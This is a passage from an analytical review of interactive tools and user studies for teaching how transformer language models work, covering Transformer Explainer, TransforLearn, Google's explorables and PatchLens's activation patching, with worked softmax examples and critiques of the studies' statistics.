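The research on simulations probably applies best, because the user of an activation explorer also changes parts of a hidden system and tries to infer how it works. There is already some evidence of the same difficulties. Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop for thirteen philosophy graduate students with no background in machine learning research. The students used a notebook to apply the logit lens to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then explored their own questions.

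Nine of the ten students who finished found signs of something interesting. One entered a list of male and female pairs, such as "king: queen" and "actor: actress", and ended it with "pilot:". The model ranked "steward" highly in some of its middle layers, but its final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student was unsure how to draw a firm conclusion about the model's general behaviour from this. Another student made so many versions of a prompt that there were too many graphs to look at.

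Lincroft and colleagues concluded that the main barrier was designing experiments rather than the logit lens itself. The students could ask questions and write single prompts without much trouble, but had difficulty turning a finding into a general test. The workshop was small and had no comparison group, but its result is very similar to what de Jong and van Joolingen describe. Ten of the thirteen students also had little or no familiarity with heatmaps, and the students struggled to relate the heatmap to the residual stream, as Kehoe and colleagues would have predicted.

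The results on data exploration apply less well to activation tools. A chart of flights directly summarizes the records, so a person who reads it correctly learns a fact about flights. An observation from a heatmap still must be tested with an intervention, so doubling the number of observations per minute helps much less.

People who animate a sorting algorithm know what every step is for, so they can show only the steps that matter. Nobody can do this for most of a language model, and parts of even the two-layer model with the induction head remain unexplained. Since animations of algorithms have still given mixed results, there is no strong reason to expect better results from pictures of neural networks.

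The advice from research on simulations to change one thing at a time works well when each variable has its own effect, but it can fail in a neural network. Suppose two attention heads both supply the surname, and either one is enough to produce the right answer. Ablating only one of them leaves the answer unchanged, so a careful student who tests each separately would conclude that neither matters. The student would have to ablate both together to discover the mistake. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 possible pairs, so a learner would need guidance about which pairs to try.

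## Transformer Explainer against a blog post and a video

Transformer Explainer gives beginners both an interactive display and the kind of guidance that research on simulations recommends. The free tool runs in a web browser and shows how GPT-2 Small turns a sentence into a prediction of the next token. Georgia Tech (2026), where most of its makers work, reports more than 563,000 users. Cho and colleagues, who built the tool, ran a randomised experiment to test whether people learn more from it than from a popular blog post or video. People who used the tool did better on a short quiz straight afterwards. The experiment doesn't show which part of the tool was responsible.

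### What users see and what they can change

The browser downloads GPT-2 Small on the first visit and stores it. The model then runs on the user's computer, so a large class can use the tool without overloading a server. The tool also includes five example prompts that the team ran in advance for people with slow connections.

The screen shows the model as a flow diagram, with the prompt on the left and a list of likely next tokens on the right. Coloured bands represent the tokens' vectors as they pass through attention and the MLP, and a band is wider where the vectors have more numbers. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, too many to draw legibly, so the diagram shows one layer and one head at a time, and users page through the rest.

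Clicking on a component shows the mathematics behind it. The attention view shows a table of dot products between queries and keys, then the same table after scaling and masking, then the attention weights that softmax produces. Users can hover over any cell to see its value. A similar view for the output shows how each candidate token's logit becomes a probability, with the equation for the token the user points at.

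Transformer Explainer users can type their own prompt and adjust the settings that control how the next token is picked. This gives them much less control than Transpector does. A new prompt changes activations throughout the model, and the settings don't change any, so users can't alter a single head on its own.

The diagram also gives little space to the residual stream. Machine learning instructors warned the team that details such as residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, could overwhelm beginners. The tool therefore draws these connections as thin lines and explains them only when the user hovers over them. That is reasonable for a first lesson, but a user who doesn't notice that each layer adds to a running sum will find it hard to work out what the model would do without a particular head.

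A text card in the corner of the screen explains the model page by page. It starts with how GPT-2 writes one token at a time, then covers the overall structure, embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens at the start), attention, the MLP and the output probabilities. A yellow finger icon shows where to click, and yellow highlights mark the parts of the diagram that the current page explains. Users can also click on a part of the diagram to open the page about it.

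### What the temperature slider teaches

Temperature is a good example of something people can learn by moving a control. In the toy model from the first section, the final logits are 2 for "Paris", 1.5 for "Rome" and 0 for "the". Before applying softmax, the program divides every logit by the temperature, *T*. The formula on *Softmax Temperature*, another interactive teaching page, gives each token a probability equal to *e*^(logit / *T*) divided by the sum of *e*^(logit / *T*) over all tokens.

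At a temperature of 0.5, the logits double to 4, 3 and 0. Raising *e* to those powers gives 54.6, 20.1 and 1, which add up to 75.7, so the probability of Paris is 54.6 / 75.7, or 0.72. At a temperature of 2, the logits halve to 1, 0.75 and 0, and the probability of Paris drops to 0.47.

| Temperature | Paris | Rome | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
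| 2 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.17 |

Paris remains the most likely token at every temperature, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number can't change their order. As the temperature rises from 1 to 2, Rome's probability barely changes, and nearly all the probability that Paris loses goes to "the". People often describe temperature as a creativity setting, and Cho and colleagues hope that using the slider will correct this idea. A higher temperature just makes the program pick unlikely tokens more often. A low temperature doesn't make the model more accurate either, because the program picks the top token more often even when that token is wrong.

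The tool has two other settings, which limit the tokens the program can choose from. Top-k keeps the *k* highest-ranked tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to more than *p*. The tool applies both after temperature, and this order matters for top-p. With *p* at 0.5 and a temperature of 1, Paris passes the threshold alone, so the program always picks it. At a temperature of 2, Paris has a probability of only 0.47, so Rome stays in too, and softmax over the two gives Rome a probability of 0.44, up from 0.

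That interaction is hard to see from the definitions of the two settings, but a user could find it within a minute by moving the sliders. This part of the tool probably suits hands-on exploration as well as any, because it has only a few steps, all visible, and shows the result immediately. But those steps all come after the last layer, so someone could master the sliders without learning what an attention head does.

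Using the slider may not correct the idea that it controls creativity either. One participant in the experiment praised being able to see how temperature, top-p and top-k affect the words and "how much creativity I want it to have". The participant may have used "creativity" only as a convenient word, but the team wanted the slider to replace that description.

### The usability study that led to the guide

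The first release showed only one head in one layer. Three instructors, two of them co-authors of the paper, said multiple heads and layers remained abstract when users could not look through them. The team added the paging controls and a more detailed view of the output probabilities, then tested the new version on 145 people. Each person used both the tool and a static blog post.

Of these participants, 74% preferred the tool. They also rated it higher on most usability questions, including enjoyment and whether they would recommend it. The ratings for ease of use and ease of understanding left more room for improvement, and some people said they did not know "what to look at first". Cho and colleagues wrote the step-by-step guide in response, and such complaints almost disappeared in the later experiment.

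This study is good evidence that people like the tool, but it measured preference and usability rather than knowledge. A quiz at this stage would have shown how much people learned from the diagram and controls before the guide existed. When the team later tested knowledge, every user of the tool had the guide.

### The experiment with 90 beginners

For the main experiment, Cho and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and paid them $12 each. They chose people who wanted to know how text-generating AI works but knew little about it, and randomly assigned each person to the tool, the blog post or the video.

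The study compared Transformer Explainer with two strong alternatives, Jay Alammar's illustrated blog post on GPT-2 and a video series with over 7.5 million views by 3Blue1Brown, a popular mathematics channel. The team cut irrelevant material, such as a passage on image generation, so that people could finish any of the three in about 30 minutes. Participants could study for up to 45 minutes, then took a seven-question multiple-choice quiz without access to the material.

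Cho and colleagues excluded 38 of the 128 initial participants, which left 30 people in each group. They kept only people who could answer at least two of three easy questions about the resource, such as what range the temperature slider covers. They also removed people who rushed through the quiz or spent five minutes or less using the resource.

These exclusions could have affected the comparison, because the check questions were different for each resource and the paper doesn't report how many people each group lost. Someone who remembers the range of a slider may also remember quiz material well. If the tool's questions were harder than the others, its group would have kept more attentive learners. The bias could also have favored the other resources. An analysis of everyone who took the quiz would help settle this.

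People who used Transformer Explainer answered 73.3% of the questions correctly, or about five out of seven. They did better than the blog group and the video group, with a p-value of 0.021 for each comparison. If the resources were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 2% of the time. Judging by the p-values and group sizes, the gap was probably around 10 to 15 percentage points, or roughly one question.

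Cho and colleagues corrected these p-values for two comparisons, but they tested only whether the tool was better, not whether it was worse. Testing for a difference in either direction would double the values to about 0.042, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

| Measure | Tool compared with blog | Tool compared with video |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz score | Higher (p = 0.021) | Higher (p = 0.021) |
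| Self-rated understanding | Higher (p = 0.006) | About the same |
| Overall learning experience | Higher (p = 0.026) | Higher (p = 0.033) |
| Mental demand | Lower (p = 0.044) | About the same |

The result for mental demand is encouraging, since operating an interactive tool takes effort that reading does not. But the material was still difficult. People who used the tool gave an average rating of 3.07 out of 5 when asked whether they could follow the explanations without much confusion, which was the highest of the three groups but barely above the midpoint.

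### Which topics people learned

The quiz covered six topics, with two questions on attention and one on each of the others. The Transformer Explainer group did better than the video group on the overall architecture (p = 0.026) and better than the blog group on output probabilities (p = 0.011). It also did better than both groups on attention, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.056 for each comparison).

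These differences could easily be due to chance. Each group gave only 30 answers on most topics, and the p-values don't account for the team looking at six topics. A simple correction, multiplying the smallest p-value by six, gives 0.066, so none would pass the usual 0.05 threshold. The overall score is much better evidence than the score on any one topic.

The sliders may also have contributed little to the advantage on output probabilities. That question asked how top-k or temperature affects text generation. Cho and colleagues included only concepts that all three resources covered, but the resources may not have covered them equally well. The researchers criticise earlier teaching materials, including another post by Alammar, for often neglecting these settings. A few good paragraphs on temperature might have helped the blog group as much as a slider.

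The MLP is the only topic without interactive elements of its own, and the group that used the tool had comparatively low quiz scores and self-ratings on it. Cho and colleagues take this as a sign that the tool's interactive parts help people learn the topics they cover.

The pattern fits that explanation, but it would look the same if the MLP were harder to understand. The quiz asked why a transformer has an MLP after attention, which is difficult to explain to a beginner in a satisfying way. Kopel also did not know what an MLP view should show. The low score may also be noise, since the team found no reliable differences in difficulty between the seven questions when it combined all three groups.

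The MLP section is partly interactive. Clicking the band that leads into it opens an animation of the matrix multiplication that expands each vector. It has no full expanded view like the one for attention, so the two sections differ in how much interaction they offer. Adding such a view and giving the same quiz to new participants would be a fairer test. If the view helps, scores on the MLP question should rise while scores on the other six stay about the same.

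### High self-ratings after the video

People who watched the video rated their understanding about as highly as people who used the tool did, but their quiz scores were as low as the blog group's. Cho and colleagues suggest the video group's sense of understanding was illusory. A clear, continuous story can make people feel they understand something they can't later recall or explain.

Some of the comments support this. One person who rated themselves 4 out of 5 wrote, "When I got to the quiz, I didn't really remember the details." Another said the video wasn't confusing but was hard to retain. Three people suggested adding quizzes or interactive activities to the video.

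We would also expect these comments from people who understood the video and then forgot it. The quiz was closed-book, and some questions used technical terms, such as one about what the query, key and value do in attention. A person might remember that attention links each word to relevant earlier words but forget which part of the process each term refers to. An open-book test could help distinguish forgetting from never having understood, because it would provide the terms but still require people to use them.

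The video group's overconfidence appeared when participants rated their understanding of particular topics, but less so when they rated how confident they were that they could explain the basics of a transformer. On that second measure, people who had used the tool gave higher ratings than those who had watched the video (p = 0.047).

Group averages are also a limited way to study overconfidence, because the same averages could arise if most people in the video group judged themselves accurately and a few were wildly overconfident. Researchers would need to compare each person's ratings with that person's answers. Still, the result is a good reason not to use self-ratings to compare a tool with a video, since by that measure the two would have looked equally effective.

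Cho and colleagues also suggest that the tool may help people judge their own understanding, because changing a setting gives immediate feedback. That is plausible for someone who expects Rome to disappear at a certain setting and then sees it stay. But a user who moves the slider without predicting the result gets no such feedback, and the tool doesn't record what users expect.

### Which part of the tool helped

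The three groups differed in more than whether they could interact with a model. The tool's users saw a single consistent diagram, changed prompts and settings, and followed a written guide. The blog post and video also had different authors, examples and wording. Any of these differences could explain an advantage of about one question.

The guide is a strong candidate because it may have prepared people unusually well for this particular quiz. It covers the quiz's six topics in the same order. The team chose those topics with help from the three instructors, who also reviewed the questions. Alammar and 3Blue1Brown wrote for a general audience without such a list, and cutting their material down to the relevant parts could not give it the same structure.

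Participants rated the guide as the most useful feature, ahead of the flow diagram and the option to use their own text. This fits the earlier research in which guided simulations helped and unguided ones often did not. In response to an open question about what had helped most, 26 of the 30 participants mentioned interactivity and 12 praised the flow diagram. These answers are consistent with the ratings, since "interactivity" can include clicking through the guide and opening the views it points to. Both the ratings and the answers are only opinions about what helped, and such opinions can be wrong. Most of Liu and Heer's participants did not think that a delay had affected them when it had.

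Cho and colleagues write that interactive features were strongly associated with better understanding. Their evidence is mainly participants' comments and the pattern of scores across topics. A more direct analysis would test whether people scored higher if they changed the prompt or moved the sliders more often. Even that could mislead, because curious people might both use the controls more and score higher. There is also some reason to doubt that live control was essential. In Lincroft and colleagues' later comparison of Transformer Explainer with PatchLens, which was inconclusive on knowledge, nine of the 29 people who used Transformer Explainer never ran a prompt.

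People who used the tool may also have done better partly because they studied for longer. Participants decided when to stop studying, and the tool's users found it more engaging than the other groups found the blog post or video. Longer study would still be a benefit of the tool, but a better-produced video could offer the same benefit.

A further experiment could test whether the live model helps people learn more than the guide alone. One group would use the full tool, and another would read the same guide with screenshots of the same diagrams. Equal quiz scores would suggest that good explanations and pictures are enough for this kind of knowledge. If the group with the full tool did better, a third group that only watched recordings could show whether people need to operate the controls themselves. The guide, pictures and order of topics would be the same in all three groups, which was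 impossible with Alammar's post and 3Blue1Brown's video.

### What the experiment did not measure

The participants took no pre-test. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, but with only 30 people in each, one group could still have begun with more knowledge. Of the 90 participants, 27 had a background in computer science or information technology, and having a few more of them than expected in the tool's group could have raised its score. Cho and colleagues adjusted for self-rated mathematical ability and familiarity with AI, and neither had a reliable effect on scores. But self-ratings are a poor substitute for a pre-test, especially here, where one group's self-ratings did not match its results.

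Cho and colleagues acknowledge several other limits, including the lack of a delayed or transfer test. The study was capped at 45 minutes, so it can't capture learners taking breaks and coming back to the tool, as they might in practice. The quiz deliberately left out the detailed mathematics, so the experiment doesn't show whether the expanded views teach it.

Cho and colleagues compared the tool with only one blog post and one video, and other materials might do better. Nearly all the participants were new to transformers. The team would like to see machine learning students compare the tool with lectures or textbooks, and expects that teachers might use it differently, for example to demonstrate an idea in class.

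The main gap in the evidence for the claim about intuition is that nobody had to predict anything. A person can correctly answer that a higher temperature makes the output more random without being able to predict how it will change a particular list of probabilities. Cho and colleagues could test prediction with the tool's existing controls by showing people three tokens and their logits, then asking which tokens the program could still pick at a given temperature and top-p.

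A test about the inside of the model would be harder to build. Participants could look at one head's attention on several sentences and then predict which earlier word it will attend to most in a new sentence. They could not practise predicting the effect of removing that head, because the tool doesn't let them remove it. At least one participant had this kind of question, about whether heads work together or specialise.

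## Other teaching tools: TransforLearn, LLM Visualization and Google's explorables

The other well-known teaching tools don't let beginners remove an attention head either, but some show parts of the calculation that Transformer Explainer leaves out. Experiments have measured what people learn from two of the tools, TransforLearn and Google's explorables.

### TransforLearn's clickable translation model

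*TransforLearn*, by Gao, Shao and colleagues, is an interactive tutorial on a transformer that translates English into Chinese. The model's six-block encoder processes the English sentence, and its six-block decoder generates the Chinese translation one token at a time. GPT-2, by contrast, has only a decoder.

The tutorial opens on a flow chart of the whole model. Clicking a block shows its parts, clicking a part shows the calculation inside it, and clicking a number highlights the numbers it came from. In the attention view, a user can pick one of eight heads, see how it produces its queries, keys and values, and then watch an animation of each step up to softmax. Unlike in Transformer Explainer, the MLP has its own full view, which shows each vector growing from 512 numbers to 2,048 and shrinking back to 512.

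Users can type their own sentence and move backwards and forwards through the translation, but they can't edit an activation. Each step forward adds the latest Chinese word to the decoder's input, so the decoder's matrices grow.

Even so, two students who already knew some deep learning used these controls to run small experiments. One typed "Why do you think you are right?" and saw that the two copies of "you" had identical vectors until the model added information about position. The other was unsure whether an "8" in the attention view meant the number of heads or the number of tokens, and found out by changing the translation step. Both chose an input to answer a specific question, which De Jong and van Joolingen's review suggests beginners seldom do without help.

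### Sixteen students and eight questions

To test the tutorial, Gao and colleagues recruited computer science students at one university. Sixteen were beginners in deep learning with no experience of transformers. Eight used TransforLearn and eight read blog posts, one by Alammar and one by Harvard's language processing group. (The paper's reference for Alammar's post is to one about retrieval transformers, a specialised variant. This would be an odd choice for beginners and may be a citation mistake.)

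The students answered eight questions adapted from job interviews at technology companies. Each answer received a score from 1 to 5, and the researchers timed the students without telling them.

| Question topic | Higher average score | Faster group |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the MLP | TransforLearn (p < 0.005) | TransforLearn (p < 0.005) |
| Key words in an attention matrix | TransforLearn (p < 0.005) | TransforLearn (p < 0.01) |
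| How the translation's final output arises | TransforLearn (p < 0.005) | No clear difference |
| Self-attention and cross-attention | TransforLearn (not significant) | No clear difference |
| Residual connections and normalization | Blog (not significant) | Blog (p = 0.022) |
| What the model computes in parallel | TransforLearn (unclear) | TransforLearn (p = 0.004) |
| Why attention scores are scaled | TransforLearn (p < 0.005) | TransforLearn (p < 0.005) |
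| How the model encodes position | TransforLearn (p < 0.005) | TransforLearn (p < 0.005) |

Lincroft and colleagues correctly summarise this as better accuracy on most questions and faster answers on several. Only the result on parallel computation is unclear, because the paper first reports a significant difference in scores (p < 0.05) and later reports that there was none. The other five significant differences in scores would remain significant after correcting for the number of questions (eight), which is impressive with only eight people in each group.

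But the students could look at their material while they answered, and the blog posts didn't contain all the answers. Gao and colleagues say that the posts didn't explain the MLP in detail, and didn't explain scaling or how position is encoded at all. The posts also had no live attention matrix from which students could read key words. These topics account for four of the five clearest differences. For those four, the experiment mainly shows that people find more answers in a resource that contains them. The blog readers' slower times fit this, since some kept rereading the posts looking for an explanation of the MLP that wasn't there.

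The blog clearly explained the purpose of residual connections and normalization. Its readers averaged 3.75 on that question, against 3.25 for TransforLearn users, and answered faster. Gao and colleagues argue that the blog readers relied on the text while the TransforLearn group thought for themselves. They may be right, but the TransforLearn group's answers were often incomplete or wrong. A clear written explanation may be better than an interactive diagram for learning why a component exists.

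The team also divided each score by the time taken and multiplied by 100 to get a "learning efficiency index". This index doesn't help much, because a student who gives up after 100 seconds and gets the lowest score, 1, has the same index (1.0) as a student who takes 500 seconds to write a perfect answer, which scores 5.

The question about scaling produced the best sign of intuition in the study. Each head in this model uses queries and keys of 64 numbers, and the model divides their dot products by the square root of 64, which is 8, before applying softmax. If two tokens have dot products of 16 and 0, softmax without scaling would give the first token a weight of more than 0.9999. With scaling, the dot products become 2 and 0, and the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. When one weight is almost exactly 1, small changes to the dot products hardly change the weights, so the model has very little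 to learn from during training.

One TransforLearn user did not know why attention values are scaled, but saw in the display that scaling made them smaller. The user correctly guessed, from a basic knowledge of softmax, that scaling keeps the training signal from vanishing. The user then asked to see the later results without scaling, and said, "I would have been more confident in my guess." The display had helped the user form a hypothesis, but testing it required an intervention that the tool did not offer.

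A fairer comparison would give the blog readers a text that covers all eight topics and would account for the five-minute walkthrough that only the TransforLearn group received. Cho and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using a closed-book quiz on shared concepts.

### Changing a sentence without seeing inside the model

Google's AI Explorables are short interactive articles about machine learning. The one on language models, "Fill in the Blank", lets people hide a word in a sentence and see which words a model would put there. They can also change the rest of the sentence and see how the predictions change. The model is a masked language model, so unlike GPT-2 it can use the words on both sides of the gap.

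A user might hide the pronoun in "The nurse said that she was tired", note how the model ranks "she" and "he", then replace "nurse" with "pilot" and compare the rankings. This is a controlled experiment in which only one word changes and the result is easy to read. But the explorable shows no activations, and the user can't tell which part of the model caused the ranking to change.

It can therefore build intuition only about how changes to the text affect the output, so it would be a useful comparison for an activation explorer. If people used one tool or the other for an hour and both groups were equally good at predicting the effect of changing a word, seeing the activations would have added nothing to that skill.

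### The experiment with 605 people

*Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025) tested "Fill in the Blank" and three other explorables, which covered fairness, diversity, and how the categories in a data set affect what a model learns from it. The team recruited American adults through Prolific and randomly assigned each to a topic. About a third used the explorable on their topic, a third read the same explanations in a static PDF, and the rest had no tutorial. The final sample was 605 people, with 47 to 51 in each combination of topic and format.

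Before and after the tutorial, participants answered two multiple-choice questions about a realistic case on their topic, one on identifying problems with a use of AI and the other on choosing good solutions. They also rated their own AI literacy on 18 statements, such as "I can operate AI applications in everyday life."

Scores on the three topics other than language models rose after people used the explorables. Zhao and colleagues conclude that interactive simulations improve AI literacy, but scores also rose among people who had no tutorial.

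| Topic | Explorable, before and after | No tutorial, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Categories in data sets | 0.53 to 0.67 (+0.14) | 0.46 to 0.58 (+0.12) |
| Diversity | 0.69 to 0.81 (+0.12) | 0.63 to 0.71 (+0.08) |
| Fairness | 0.47 to 0.77 (+0.30) | 0.39 to 0.75 (+0.36) |

The average gain is 0.19 in both columns. People who spent at least several minutes with an explorable improved no more, on average, than people who went straight from one set of questions to the next. People given the static PDFs improved about as much, with gains of 0.14 on diversity and 0.29 on fairness.

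Zhao and colleagues also ran a regression across all four topics, adjusting for pre-test scores. The PDF group scored 0.01 lower than the explorable group, and the group without a tutorial scored 0.04 lower than the explorable group. Neither difference was significant. The standard error was about 0.03, so the true advantage of an explorable over no tutorial could plausibly be as large as 0.10 or as small as zero. The researchers acknowledge that they found no significant difference between the formats, but their abstract and conclusion rely on the improvement within the explorable group.

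The fairness group gained 0.36 without any teaching, probably because many people missed the word "FALSE" in a question on the first test or found that question confusing. Everyone assigned to a topic got the same two cases in the same order, one before the tutorial and one after it. The first fairness case asked people to pick the one FALSE statement out of four, and the second asked them to select every true one. On this part of the test, the group without a tutorial went from 0.25, the score expected from random guessing on the first question, to 0.69.

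### Why scores fell on language models

On the language-model topic, scores fell in all three groups. The drop was significant in the explorable and PDF groups (p = 0.01 for each) but not in the group without a tutorial (p = 0.11). Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are harder to learn about because they are probabilistic and less intuitive, and that learners may need more guidance, such as worked examples.

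The subject's difficulty could explain why a tutorial failed to help, but it can't easily explain why people who had no tutorial got worse, since difficulty doesn't make people forget what they knew a few minutes earlier.

Lincroft and colleagues propose that the representation learners were given may be the problem, and that showing them a model's internal state might help. This proposal has the same difficulty, because the group without a tutorial saw no representation of a language model at all. It may still be right about how to teach the subject, but the falling scores are not evidence for it.

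Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because two results on the same topic were in the same direction, each with p = 0.01. The fall in all three groups is much weaker evidence against chance, since it would happen one time in eight if the true change were zero in every group.

The simplest explanation is that the second case was harder. In the pre-test, participants read about a model that summarised scientific papers and was withdrawn after three days. In the post-test, they read about a lawyer who used a chatbot to draft a brief. Scores fell significantly on the question about solutions, which looks tricky in the lawyer version. The sensible answers there appear to include using a language model to draft parts of the brief if a professional checks them. Someone who had just read that the chatbot cited cases that didn't exist could reasonably leave that box unticked. In the science version,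 the good answers are plainly the cautious ones, such as expert review.

Zhao and colleagues could check this with data they already have. After their own topic, participants answered questions on the other three. People assigned to diversity got the lawyer case, while those assigned to fairness or data sets got the science case. Since assignment was random, lower scores on the lawyer case would show it was harder. In a new study, half of each group could take the two cases in the opposite order.

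There is little sign that the tutorials made things worse, although only the two groups that had one showed a significant fall. Those groups finished with scores of 0.66 and 0.68, slightly above the 0.63 of people who had no tutorial.

Whatever caused the fall, the test measured little of what "Fill in the Blank" teaches. A person could learn to predict how the model's candidates change when "nurse" becomes "pilot" without knowing how a lawyer should use a chatbot.

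### Transfer and confidence

The strongest result in favour of the explorables came from questions on topics that participants had not studied. Among people with equal scores on the topic they studied, those who used an explorable did better on these questions than those who had no tutorial (p = 0.001). They did not do significantly better than those who read the PDF (p = 0.19), so the benefit may come from the explanations, which both groups had.

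Zhao and colleagues also treat similar scores on studied and unstudied topics as a sign of transfer, but scores can also be similar because people learned nothing about the topic they studied. For people who used "Fill in the Blank", the difference was 0.00, which would count as almost perfect transfer, yet their scores on language models had fallen.

By contrast, average self-rated AI literacy among explorable users rose most on the language-model topic, from 3.56 to 3.77 out of 5. If the second case was harder, this doesn't prove that people became overconfident. The regression found essentially no difference in self-ratings between the explorables and the PDFs either.

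The team also logged what people did in the explorables, which allowed an analysis that the Transformer Explainer study lacked. For most topics and measures, people who interacted more did not clearly improve more, even after adjusting for time spent. Exceptions included a moderate correlation on fairness (r = 0.36), but the team tested so many correlations that a few would reach significance by chance.

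### Tools without a learning test

LLM Visualization, by Brendan Bycroft, shows the arithmetic in more detail than any of the tools above. In *AnimatedLLM*, Kasner and Dušek (2026) date it to 2023 and describe it as a walkthrough of the individual matrix multiplications in a decoder. It draws each of these operations in three dimensions for a working nano-GPT, a very small GPT model, and users can zoom in on any part.

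This level of detail requires a small model. In TransforLearn's translation model, the MLP in a single block has two matrices of 512 by 2,048 numbers, or about 2.1 million weights, which is too many for anyone to inspect on a screen. Bycroft also fixed the prompt, so the tool can show each step in depth but users can't see what a different input would do.

A user could still make limited predictions, such as working out a number in a matrix product before looking at it. This would test whether they can follow the arithmetic, but not whether they understand what a head does across different texts. Neither Lincroft and colleagues nor Kasner and Dušek cite a controlled test of LLM Visualization, and there may not be one, so the value of its third dimension is unknown. An experimenter could measure that value by comparing the tool with a flat layout of the same matrices.

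Papers on two newer tools report feedback but do not measure learning. *ViT-Explainer* (Hernandez, Fernández-Espinosa and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. Users can upload a picture, see which patches each head attends to, and use the logit lens to follow the scores for labels such as "dog" through 24 layers.

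To keep the attention matrices readable, the tool cuts each image into only nine patches. With one extra token that collects information for the final answer, each matrix has 10 × 10 = 100 weights. A more usual grid of 14 by 14 patches would give 197 × 197 = 38,809. With so few patches, the model sometimes gets details such as a dog's breed wrong, and Hernandez and colleagues warn that its attention may behave differently than it would at the usual resolution. Users might therefore form an accurate intuition about the tool's model that doesn't hold for ordinary vision transformers.

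Six computer science students, five of whom already knew about deep learning, tried it. They gave it an average of 90 out of 100 on a standard usability scale and reported little frustration. One said that seeing the prediction change layer by layer "made the depth make sense". The study had no knowledge test or comparison group, and one beginner is too few to show whether beginners can learn from it.

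AnimatedLLM is for people with less technical knowledge, including high-school students. It animates, step by step, how a model generates text and how training compares its prediction with the correct next token. Kasner and Dušek ran several models, including Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3, on a chosen set of prompts in advance and stored the results. Users can pause, step through and switch examples, but they can't enter their own prompts. The team showed early versions at outreach events and reports that feedback was "generally positive".

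## PatchLens against Transformer Explainer

PatchLens lets beginners replace one of a model's activations and see how the answer changes, which the other teaching tools don't allow. It runs in a browser and requires no code. Lincroft and colleagues, who built it at Northeastern University, compared it with Transformer Explainer in a randomised trial with 61 people. PatchLens users wrote many more prompts of their own and found the session slightly less demanding, but they scored no better on a quiz, and possibly worse.

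### The grid

PatchLens draws a grid for each prompt, with a row for every token position and a column for every layer. It applies the logit lens to each activation and prints the top-ranked word in the matching cell, with darker shading for a higher probability. Arrows follow the residual stream from one layer to the next, and the last cell of the last row shows the model's prediction for the next token.

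Clicking on a cell lists its ten highest-ranked tokens and highlights every cell that could have influenced it. Information can come only from earlier layers, which are to the left, and earlier tokens, which are above, so the highlighted area never extends down or to the right. This is a good use of spatial layout because the rule is the same for every prompt and users can see it without reading about masks.

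The screen fits between 8 and 12 layers, but the largest available model, Llama-3.1-405B, has 126. Users can therefore hide some layers or show only every second one.

A laptop could not run such models, so PatchLens sends the work to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a publicly funded American service that runs large open models for research and teaching. Lincroft and colleagues describe PatchLens as the first browser tool to offer these techniques to non-experts on models of this size. NDIF has its own web app, Workbench, for running experiments without code, so PatchLens is new mainly because it is designed for beginners.

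Its guided tutorial has nine units and 18 prompts, which the team tested in advance to make sure they gave readable results. One is "Earlier I told you my favorite color. My favorite color is", which shows that the model's output depends only on its training and the prompt. Users can ask for hints, which begin by suggesting where to look and end by giving a working setup.

### Turning Rome into Paris

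The paper's main example gives Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and the same sentence about the Colosseum. The model completes them with "Paris" and "Rome". The landmark names end at the same position, where one grid has "Tower" and the other has "um", the last piece of "Colosseum".

The user clicks on the cell for "Tower" at layer 20, where "France" ranks first and "Paris" third, and drags it onto the cell for "um" at layer 20 in the Colosseum grid. PatchLens reruns the Colosseum prompt, but replaces the vector at that position and layer with the one from "Tower". A third grid shows the result, with different colours for the inserted cell, the cells that the change could not reach and the later cells whose values changed. The model now answers "Paris".

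Each cell shows only the token closest to its activation, and later layers still have to combine the landmark with the request for a city, so someone who took the display literally might have wrongly expected "France".

The edit changes an answer that the model gives five tokens later. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) proposes that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention in later layers copies them to the end of the prompt. This would explain the edit's effect, because attention would copy information about the Eiffel Tower from "um". A patch at a much later layer would probably fail, because attention would already have copied the facts about the Colosseum.

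### What one patch leaves open

The patch shows that the vector from "Tower" is enough to produce "Paris" in this prompt, but not that the Eiffel Tower prompt needs that vector to give the same answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that these are separate questions. To find out whether the vector is needed, the user would have to drag the other way, from "um" to "Tower", and see whether "Paris" disappears.

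The patch also doesn't show that "um" was the only place where the model stored the Colosseum's location. Suppose Rome has a logit of 6 and Paris has 2 before the patch, and ignore all other tokens. If the patch adds 5 to Paris, the logits are 6 and 7, and Paris has a probability of 0.73. If it subtracts 5 from Rome instead, the logits are 1 and 2, and the probability of Paris is still 0.73. In the first case, all of the model's evidence for Rome remains, but Paris now has a higher logit. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking each answer's score separately for this reason.

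Looking only at the top word can hide a partial effect. Adding 2 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 7.4, but whether that changes the top word depends on the token's starting probability. If "Paris" starts at 0.2%, it rises to about 1.5% and the cell still shows "Rome". If it starts at 30%, it rises to 76% and becomes the answer.

The choice of prompts also affects what patching can find. These two differ only in the landmark, so patching between them can't locate the activations that lead the model to answer with a city. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that if the source were an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, the same method would locate where the model represents the language.

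A patch that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because the vector it moved may still hold part of the relevant information. Lincroft and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the information was somewhere else. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A first-layer head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron makes "Prize" more likely only if both words are present there. Suppose a user tries to produce "Prize" in a prompt made of two random words. Moving only the starting vector for "Peace" will fail, even though it holds one of the two words required. Moving the vector from the same position one layer later will work, because by then it contains both.

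Researchers deal with these problems by patching many cells across many pairs of prompts. PatchLens's makers deliberately limited it to one cell and one pair at a time, and they acknowledge that the result might not hold for other prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, warns that even a mechanism confirmed by interventions may be only one of several that produce the behaviour.

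### Raw or fitted lens

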